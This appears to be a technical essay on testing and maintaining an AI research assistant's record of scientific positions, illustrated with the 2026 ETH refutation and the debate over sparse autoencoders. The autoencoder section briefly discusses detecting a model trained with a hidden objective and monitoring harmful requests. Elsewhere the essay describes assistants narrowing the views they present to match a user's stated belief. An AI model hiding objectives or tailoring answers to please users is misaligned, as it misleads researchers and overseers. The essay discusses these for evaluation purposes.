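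If one entry changed, a reasonable start is to test ten wordings of its question, ten dependent questions and 100 unchanged ones. The maintainer asks each question three times and takes the most common result. Some answers will still change by chance, so the maintainer should count changes in both directions. Suppose 12 unchanged questions go from right to wrong and three go from wrong to right. If the update had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the update has probably done some harm. A split of nine to six could easily occur by chance.

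The changed questions have to be new for each revision. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) reports that test sets built on changes from 2021 to 2023, such as who leads Britain, soon stopped being useful because newer models had learned the changes in training. The unchanged questions can stay the same for years, as long as somebody checks that their answers are still correct.

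### From single questions to a research task

The maintainer should run the questions on the bare model, with search and stored entries turned off, and then on the full assistant that researchers use. If the maintainer changed only the stored entries, the bare model should answer as before. If it doesn't, the developer has changed something too. If the bare model gives the new range but the full assistant gives the old one, the search is probably returning outdated documents.

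An assistant can answer single questions well and still do poorly on a longer task, where the range is only one of many things it has to handle. A few tests should therefore ask for a realistic product, such as a two-page literature review on preventing urinary infections in children, without mentioning the changed question. The maintainer then checks whether the draft presents the current positions and whether its recommendations follow from them.

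Drafts can fail because the assistant never found the relevant papers. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best research agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92% of the papers that experts had cited in their surveys. Three newer agents reached at most 25.14%, mainly by listing more papers, which made their lists less precise. An expert's reference list isn't the only good one, so these figures somewhat understate how well the agents did. But a draft based on such a search could easily omit a minority position that rests on two or three papers.

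Existing benchmarks for research reports cover part of this. According to *DEER* (2025), ReportBench and DeepScholar-Bench check which papers a report selects and whether its citations support its content. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim to its citation, then to the cited passage, and then checks whether the source is reliable. That last check would catch a superseded review, so the maintainer has to compare the draft's references with the record of superseded findings.

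### Scoring coverage

With W as the reference range and A as the positions that the assistant presents as credible, coverage is the share of the range that the assistant includes:

coverage = (number of positions in both A and W) / (number in W).

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, used this measure for OvertonBench, the first large benchmark of its kind. They recruited 1,208 people, chosen to represent the American population. The 60 questions covered subjects such as gun control, religion and family. For each of three questions, each person wrote down their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model counted as covering a viewpoint if the group rated its answer at least 4 out of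 5 on average.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. Covering just one viewpoint per question would score 0.169. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.687. Some of the shortfall may come from the measure. An average of 4 is hard to reach because people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

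Poole-Dayan and colleagues also wanted a cheaper way to test new models, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on 15 of the questions. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the scores based on its predictions and the human scores, where 1 means the same order. But they replaced the human ratings for only one of the eight models at a time, which makes a high correlation much easier to get. Ranking all eight by Gemini's predictions gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human order, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The human scores are close together, so small errors can reorder them, but a maintainer comparing two versions of an assistant will often face equally small differences. An automated judge can find answers that need a closer look, but people should decide whether the new version is better.

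OvertonBench needs changes before it can test scientific answers. It compares answers with the public's views on subjective questions, and its record of those views has no date, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that the window of acceptable views shifts. A scientific test would instead use the dated entry that the maintainer compiled from reviews and specialists. It would keep OvertonBench's best feature, asking people who hold a position whether the answer represents it fairly. For a small field, one or two specialists per position may have to be enough.

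*Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, by Fane and Surdeanu, comes closer to science by testing four models on 1,139 factual claims from Wikidata on which sources disagree. None of the models acknowledged the disputes reliably, and letting them reason first made their performance worse overall. These disputes depend on whose authority a reader accepts, but many scientific disputes depend on how to weigh evidence.

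### Why coverage needs a validity check

An assistant could get full coverage by listing every position anyone has ever held. Precision catches this:

precision = (number of positions in both A and W) / (number in A).

Suppose the reference range has five positions, and the assistant lists four, of which three are in the range and one has been refuted. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.60, and its precision is 3/4, or 0.75. If it listed 20 positions that included all five, its coverage would rise to 1 and its precision would fall to 0.25. A refuted position that the assistant mentions only as history doesn't count.

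*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured this trade-off on creative tasks. Making five models' outputs more random raised coverage of people's ideas for using everyday objects from 0.208 to 0.495, but lowered the share of outputs that resembled any human idea from 0.971 to 0.917. A second group of people covered 0.889 of the first group's ideas, so even people did not reach full coverage. A maintainer can set a similar benchmark by asking two specialists to answer the test questions from memory and scoring their answers in the same way.

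Overall scores can hide a failed update. If a revision replaces one of five positions and the assistant still lists the old five, its coverage and precision are both 0.80, which are better scores than those of the assistant in the previous example. The maintainer therefore has to report separately whether the assistant added each new position and dropped each removed one.

Coverage also ignores how much support the answer gives each position. If an entry records specialists' shares p_i and the assistant conveys shares q_i, the total variation distance is

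½ Σ |p_i − q_i|.

If experts split 50/30/20 and the assistant conveys 80/15/5, half the sum of the absolute differences is ½ × (0.30 + 0.15 + 0.15) = 0.30, so the assistant has attributed 30% of the support to the wrong position. If the answer uses words such as "most specialists", several readers can estimate the shares it conveys, and the maintainer can average their estimates. The antibiotics entry has no survey figures yet, so the test can only check whether the assistant gives the right status and certainty.

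Coverage and distance measure different failures. If 90% of specialists hold one of two positions and the assistant mentions only that one, the distance is just 0.10, but coverage is 0.50. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) found the reverse in some models that wrote book reviews. They came close to covering the whole range of readers' perspectives but gave the rarer ones too little space.

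A distance of zero can also be misleading. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still gets the overall 50/50 split exactly right, but its distance within each group is 0.6. An assistant could likewise swap the views of paediatricians and kidney specialists, so if it attributes a position to a particular group, the test should check that group's figures.

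### Checking the grader

A model can grade most of the answers, but it may not follow the current entry even when given it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with wrong ones and asked models to grade strictly by the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. With plausible replacements, which are more like a changed verdict, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The graders often rejected answers that matched the reference because the reference contradicted what they had learned, so a grader like this would mark a successful update as a failure.

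GPT-5 did much better, falling only from 97.6% to 95.3% with random replacements. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may be worse graders, because GPT-5.2 was the model most affected by such conflicts in its experiments. But that is an inference from other tasks, and Lee and colleagues' direct measurement of GPT-5 is more reassuring. To check a particular grader, a person can grade 20 answers by hand, half of them giving the old range and half the new. The maintainer then uses the model only if it agrees with nearly all of those grades.

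Graders also miscount positions. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that models tend to overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text. It is safer to give the grader the list of positions, including the ones removed, and ask, for each one, whether the answer presents it as credible. The grader can then copy out any unlisted position for a person to check. It shouldn't infer that an answer supports one position because it omits another. Slocum and colleagues used this rule when they tested implanted beliefs, so a model that didn't mention the false claim got no credit for believing the true one.

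### What each failure looks like

Different failures need different repairs, and comparing the three groups of questions helps to tell them apart.

| Failure | Changed questions | Dependent questions | Unchanged questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old range intact | Same answers as before | Same answers as before | No change |
| New position named but not used | New position appears | Answers still follow the old range | No change |
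| Overcorrection | New position appears, but others that still belong are missing | Answers treat the new position as certain | Some answers may now favour the newest finding |
| Unchanged questions disturbed | Right | Mostly right | More answers get worse than better |
| Range shrinks when the user states a view | Right in neutral wording, fewer positions otherwise | May follow the user's view | Little change |

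If the full assistant still gives the old range, the software may not have matched the question to its entry. The maintainer can check this by looking at the input the model received. If the entry was there, the model's answer left out some or all of it, and a template for the positions may help.

An assistant might state a new position without applying it, which is easy to miss because it answers direct questions about the position correctly. For example, it might say that antibiotics have a small benefit at most and then, in a draft plan for a clinic, assume that they prevent two thirds of infections. The simplest repair is to add the position's main consequences to its entry. If the maintainer edited the model's weights, the training documents may have left those consequences out.

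Overcorrection usually produces high precision and low coverage. A maintainer who checks only whether the new position appeared may mistake it for success. If answers to unchanged questions get worse after retraining, replay can help. Zhang and colleagues found that replaying a small set of well-known facts worked better than replaying facts chosen regardless of how well known they were. The maintainer should leave the replayed facts out of the test, which would otherwise measure only whether the model retained what it was just trained on.

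The last failure in the table doesn't appear if every test question is neutral. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) built a test, PluralEval, from about 1,200 Reddit threads. They split the comments into single opinions, grouped similar ones, and checked which groups a model's answers covered. Coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, mainly because the models left out opposing views. The models also became worse at judging how popular opinions were. In one check, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time after a neutral question and 71.2% of the time after a biased one.

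PluralEval pools several answers to each question, as one of the paper's reviewers pointed out, so a user who reads a single answer probably sees fewer views than the scores suggest. Its automated matching is also lenient. The matches agreed with human judgments on 80 of 100 pairs, and most of the errors came from counting related but different opinions as the same. For a scientific range, such a matcher might count "antibiotics prevent most infections" as the same position as "antibiotics may prevent a few".

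An AI might change which positions it calls credible to match the user's view. This could be common, because researchers often mention their favourite hypothesis when they ask for help. To test for it, the maintainer can ask each changed question neutrally, then as someone who holds the old position, and then as someone who holds the new one. The emphasis may reasonably differ, but the list of credible positions should stay the same.

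It is best to set the pass marks before the second run. An update might pass if the new position appears in at least nine of the ten wordings, no positions are lost when the user states a view, and results on the unchanged questions show no clear decline. If the update fails, a maintainer who kept a copy of the previous version can return to it while looking for the cause.

### Training a model for coverage

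Developers can also use coverage as a training signal. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* does this by scoring a model's practice answers, much as developers do with rubrics. In simplified form, the score is

1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + up to 0.2 for format,

where uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed. The training worked well for its purpose. On an adjusted version of OvertonBench, it raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.337 to 0.428, close to the 0.441 of the much larger GPT-5.4. Both comparison scores came from models that had explicit instructions to give several perspectives.

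When the researchers removed uniqueness from the score, the answers kept getting longer, because repeating perspectives in slightly different words could raise coverage. But even with uniqueness included, the formula doesn't penalise a distinct position that isn't in the reference. An answer with three of the five positions in a range scores 1.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 = 1.2, plus the points for format. Adding a refuted position doesn't change the score, because coverage stays the same and all four positions are distinct. A model that is unsure about a position therefore loses nothing by listing it and gains 0.3 if the position is in the reference.

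An outdated reference would also reward outdated positions directly, as an outdated rubric would. Nobody seems to have tested how much this matters. The method's training questions are about values, where few positions are refuted, so its designers had less reason to worry about this.

One remedy is to replace coverage in the score with F1, calculated from coverage and precision. The answer with three valid positions then gets 0.75 for this part, and adding the refuted one lowers it to 0.67. But F1 also rewards the model for leaving out a sound new position that the maintainer hasn't yet added to the reference. Before training penalises positions outside the range, a person should therefore review the ones the model often lists. The training entries also need to be different from the test entries, because otherwise a high score may mean only that the model has memorised the reference.

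## Two revisions from start to finish

A scientific position can be overturned in a day by a single proof, or shift over years as partial results come in and researchers answer one another. In October 2026, computer scientists abandoned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind hundreds of published results, almost overnight. Alignment researchers changed their minds much more slowly about sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable concepts inside language models. The ranges of positions in the tables below are the author's illustrations and don't come from a survey of specialists.

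### A hypothesis refuted in a day

Suppose someone has n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and a setting of all the switches satisfies the rule if at least one of the three is in its named position. 3-SAT is the problem of finding out whether any setting satisfies every rule. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains that this is hard because the number of settings grows so quickly. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, but a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

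Researchers have long had faster methods than trying every setting, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of switches. In August 2026, the best general algorithm took about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n), according to the entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* in an online database of open problems. At that rate, the work doubles with every 2.6 extra switches.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on its hardest inputs. Better algorithms could then lower the 0.386, but not below c. The strong version, SETH, concerns rules that name k switches instead of three. Under SETH, for every ε above zero there is some k for which no algorithm can finish in 2^((1−ε)n)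 steps, so as the rules get longer, no algorithm can do much better than trying every setting. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes it, with a proof checked in Lean. Lance Fortnow, who runs a blog with Bill Gasarch, gives the running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

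2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. So for any constant c > 0, the algorithm needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. An Anthropic model had found its own algorithm on 16 October with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that both companies announced their results on the same Monday.

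Before that Monday, an assistant was right to present ETH as the standard assumption. Beame (2024), in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, told students that exponential difficulty seemed a reasonable conjecture. Gasarch called ETH "widely believed" in a draft from about two years ago. He published the draft unchanged in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) because it had become so dated. GPT-6 Astra's training data ends on 30 April 2026, 179 days before the refutation, so without a search it will still give the old view.

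The maintainer doesn't need careful likelihoods to apply the α rule here, because nobody could have a correct proof that ETH is false if it were true. ETH's weight therefore drops to zero, whatever the threshold. The maintainer does have to check that Lean verified the right statement, because it will accept a valid proof of a wrongly worded theorem. Szeider made this check in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH. Two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs by 28 October.

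| Position | Model with data to 30 April 2026 | 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time (ETH) | Leading | Refuted |
| With long rules, almost nothing beats trying every setting (SETH) | Credible | Refuted |
| 3-SAT takes nearly exponential time (the Satisfiability Hypothesis) | Follows from ETH, so seldom mentioned | Credible |
| Finding k points that are all linked to each other takes about as long as checking every group of k | Leading, because of ETH | Credible, as is the opposite |
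| P ≠ NP | Leading, unproved | Leading, unproved |

The last row stays the same because P versus NP is about polynomial time, such as n² or n³ steps. The new algorithm's running time grows faster than any polynomial, so 3-SAT may still have no polynomial-time algorithm, in which case P would not equal NP. On 4 November, Fortnow confirmed in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P versus NP was still unsolved. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers have considered this problem a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. An assistant that confuses the two problems would remove P versus NP from the range even though it is still open.

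### Checking what depended on it

Many papers contain results of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard". Once ETH is refuted, such a result is still valid, but it no longer gives a reason to believe the problem is hard. As Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, the problem may still be hard.

Let H be the hypothesis and C a conclusion that follows from it. Before the refutation, the probability of C was

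P(C) = P(H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(C | H is false).

Suppose specialists had given H a probability of 0.9, and C a probability of 0.4 if H were false. Refuting H then lowers C's probability from 0.94 to 0.4. To revise C, the maintainer therefore has to judge how much reason there is to believe it apart from H, which differs from one conclusion to the next.

Refuting the hypothesis also refuted some conclusions drawn from it. Independent Set is the problem of finding the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists it among the problems that researchers can translate into 3-SAT without adding too many variables. Independent Set therefore now has a subexponential algorithm, which ETH had ruled out.

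For other problems, the translation is too wasteful. If the chosen points also have to form one connected group, the natural translation needs about n log n variables. Putting that number into the new running time gives an exponent of roughly

n log n × log log n / √(log n) = n √(log n) log log n,

which is larger than n, so the algorithm is no help. Fortnow makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithm still takes roughly 2^n steps. An assistant that told a researcher to expect faster route planning would have overcorrected.

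A third group of conclusions still holds in a weaker form if researchers replace ETH with a more modest assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. The paper proves that SH is equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithm doesn't contradict SH, because it reduces the exponent only by a factor of √(log n), which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

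Their method for converting old results is simple. Suppose a known translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a problem of size N = s^b. If someone could solve that problem in 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps, they could solve the formula in

2^(s^(b(1/b − ε))) = 2^(s^(1 − bε))

steps, which SH rules out. For finding a round trip through every point of a network drawn without crossing links, b is 2. ETH ruled out any algorithm with an exponent that grows more slowly than √N, and SH rules out N^(1/2 − ε). The old result loses only a sliver of its exponent.

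SH can't recover distinctions as fine as a logarithm. For some problems, ETH used to rule out exponents smaller than k log k, but SH rules out only k^(1−ε). *Running-Time Lower Bounds* (Molter, 2026) recovers several of the ETH results from the standard assumption that no algorithm finds k mutually linked points among n in F(k) × n^c steps, where c is fixed and F is any computable function. Six of its seven new bounds match the old exponents, with an extra technical condition. Stefan Szeider has proposed a third assumption that also recovers some of the results. A maintainer should record which assumption each surviving result now uses, because any of the three could fail next. Brunner and colleagues already list fallbacks in case SH fails.

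In the same month that ETH was overturned, Anthropic found slightly faster algorithms for two other problems that researchers had thought impossible to speed up in this way. One is 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The new algorithm takes n^1.9992 steps, below the supposed limit of about n². Gasarch lists 15 to 20 problems on Computational Complexity that are equivalent to 3SUM, and all of them now have faster algorithms too. The outcome is less clear where the translation works in only one direction. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), on a related assumption, says the affected lower bounds have lost their basis, so faster algorithms are possible again but don't follow automatically.

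When several assumptions fail at once, tracing the consequences of one isn't enough. Max-kSAT is the problem of finding the switch settings that satisfy as many rules as possible. According to *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026), the refutation of ETH gives a faster algorithm when the number of rules is proportional to the number of switches, but has no bearing on the general hypothesis that Max-kSAT is hard. The same paper refutes that hypothesis by another method. A maintainer who checked only what followed from the refutation of ETH would have left the general hypothesis in the range.

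Dependent conclusions are much easier to find if somebody recorded them beforehand. The database entry on 3-SAT has a field for the hypotheses behind each hardness claim, which contains "ETH, SETH". If every entry in a reference range had such a field, the maintainer could have found everything to review with one search on 26 October. The maintainer would then record whether each result is now false, open, or supported by a named replacement. *Precedence Constraint Scheduling on a Fixed Number of Machines* (2026) similarly states the assumptions behind each of its results, instead of relying on ETH or SETH.

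### Getting the refutation into answers

Retrieval could have brought the refutation into answers on the day it was announced, and a maintainer could have corrected a stored reference range the same day. If the next model is as far behind at launch as GPT-6 Astra was (126 days), its weights can't include the refutation before 1 March 2027. Even then, its training data will contain only a few months of text about the refutation, alongside 27 years of papers that assume ETH.

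A researcher may ask whether Independent Set has a subexponential algorithm without mentioning ETH or a date, and a model may then skip the search and answer that there is none unless ETH fails. The software should also load the ETH entry for questions about problems whose results depend on ETH. The hypothesis field makes this possible.

The search can also return the wrong version of a paper. In 2017, Pasin Manurangsi revised a paper showing that, if ETH holds, it is hard even to approximate the densest part of a network. On 27 October 2026, a day after the refutation, Manurangsi posted a new version that relies on a weaker hypothesis. If the index still holds the 2017 text, the assistant will get a result with a false premise and find no retraction notice.

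News coverage could push the assistant too far the other way. Brunner and colleagues contrast a *WIRED* headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant" with the many results that survive under SH. Cautious wording in papers from November may also mislead the assistant. Molter qualifies the refutation with "if the reported bounds hold", and an assistant that read only such papers might present ETH as an open question, even though the machine-checked proof has settled it.

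The entry should say that the refutation changes the theory but not everyday software. The most likely practical mistake is to tell an engineer that hard scheduling or chip-design problems have become easy. Szeider calculated that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts on Computational Complexity that no version will ever beat the methods in today's practical solvers.

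### A method that lost and regained standing

The revision on sparse autoencoders had no single turning point comparable to 26 October. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. Elhage and colleagues argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that a model can store more concepts than it has numbers by letting the concepts overlap. A single number then responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret.

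A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to separate them. It is a small network that converts the activations x into a much longer list of features f, and then rebuilds the activations from those features:

f = max(0, Ex + b), x̂ = Df + d.

Training adjusts the tables of weights E and D and the offsets b and d to make

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i

as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises high feature values, so only a few features are active for any one token. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name.

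The early results were impressive. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic separated 512 neurons of a tiny model into about 4,000 features, which human raters found much easier to interpret than the neurons. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When they artificially increased the activation of the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model described itself as the bridge. They also found features related to deception and unsafe code, which raised hopes that SAEs could one day reveal a dangerous model.

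Even then, SAEs had a known weakness. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computation.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Smith et al.) reported negative results on SAEs and made further basic research on them a lower priority. The team had tried to detect harmful requests, including ones unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples, was almost perfect. A detector that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A detector with about 20 features handled familiar requests well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Linear probes also did worse on activations reconstructed by the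 SAE, so the SAE had discarded useful information.

Two other papers from early 2025 had similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAEs with simpler methods on 113 classification datasets and found that SAEs had no consistent advantage. In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that prompting a model steered it better than SAE features did. The three findings are not fully independent, since members of the DeepMind team also worked on Kantamneni and colleagues' paper.

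All three tests used concepts that the researchers could already name. Peng and colleagues (2025) based their reply on this in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so it can't find something that nobody thought to label, whereas an SAE can at least suggest where to look.

There is some evidence that this works. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded with SAEs among their tools, but they could also search the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. Anthropic later used SAE features to examine what had changed during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of SAEs and related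 tools, although its team had moved away from basic SAE research nine months earlier.

| Position | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 | December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With enough scale, SAEs will give a nearly complete account of a model's concepts | Credible, many hopes | Credible, losing support | Weakly supported |
| SAEs beat simpler methods at detecting or steering known concepts | Credible, little tested | No longer supported | No longer supported |
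| SAEs help to discover concepts nobody was looking for | Credible | Credible, often overlooked | Leading |
| SAEs aren't worth further work | Few supporters | Credible | Credible, a minority view |

The newest evidence in this table is from December 2025, so the last column has that date. The column shouldn't be presented as the field's view in late 2026 until the maintainer has searched another year of papers and posts and asked the main research groups.

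### Why the scope had to change

A maintainer who had recorded only the position "SAEs are useful for safety research" would have handled the 2025 results badly. Suppose the position had a weight of 0.70, its opposite had 0.30, and the maintainer judged the negative results ten times as probable under the opposite. The position's weight would have fallen to 0.19. A second set of equally strong results would have lowered it to 0.02, and the α rule would have removed the position.

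The result changes if the maintainer first divides the position by task. The factor of ten applies in full to detecting known concepts. Nobody tested the discovery of unknown concepts, so the negative results are about equally probable whether or not the position on that use is correct, and its weight stays close to 0.70. Most of the revision therefore consists of splitting a broad position into several narrower ones and changing how the assistant describes each.

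Without that revision, the assistant's advice depends heavily on when its knowledge ends. If a researcher wants to build a monitor for harmful requests, an assistant with knowledge up to mid-2024 might recommend training an SAE, which could take weeks and produce a worse detector than a linear probe. If another researcher wants to find out whether a model learned an unexpected behavior in training, an assistant with knowledge up to mid-2025 might warn against SAEs because a leading laboratory had moved away from them, although the case for SAEs is strongest for this use.

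Coverage and precision scores would not reveal this, since both assistants might list nearly the same positions. An evaluator would see it by asking each assistant to plan the two researchers' projects.

Retrieval would again have been the quickest option, but riskier than for ETH. The DeepMind team published its results as a blog post, so a search limited to journals and conference papers would have missed them. A search that found only the post would probably have led the assistant to dismiss the method entirely. A stored entry is the better choice here, with someone reviewing it every few months and searching separately for each position and for replies to any striking result. Retraining could give a model a one-sided view because of its cutoff date, since data ending in April 2025 would have included the criticism but few of the replies.

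The maintainer also has to check other entries that relied on the early optimism:

- Any advice to monitor models with SAE features needs a comparison with a linear probe on the same data, including unfamiliar examples.
- A claim that a model has a "deception feature" needs evidence beyond the feature's name. Researchers should show that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, and that it doesn't simply respond to stories about lying.
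- Studies that trace a model's reasoning with transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs, may also miss information that the reconstruction discards. They need a check of how much of the original behaviour the reconstruction preserves.
- The theory that models store concepts in overlapping form can keep its standing, because toy models and other experiments support it without SAEs.
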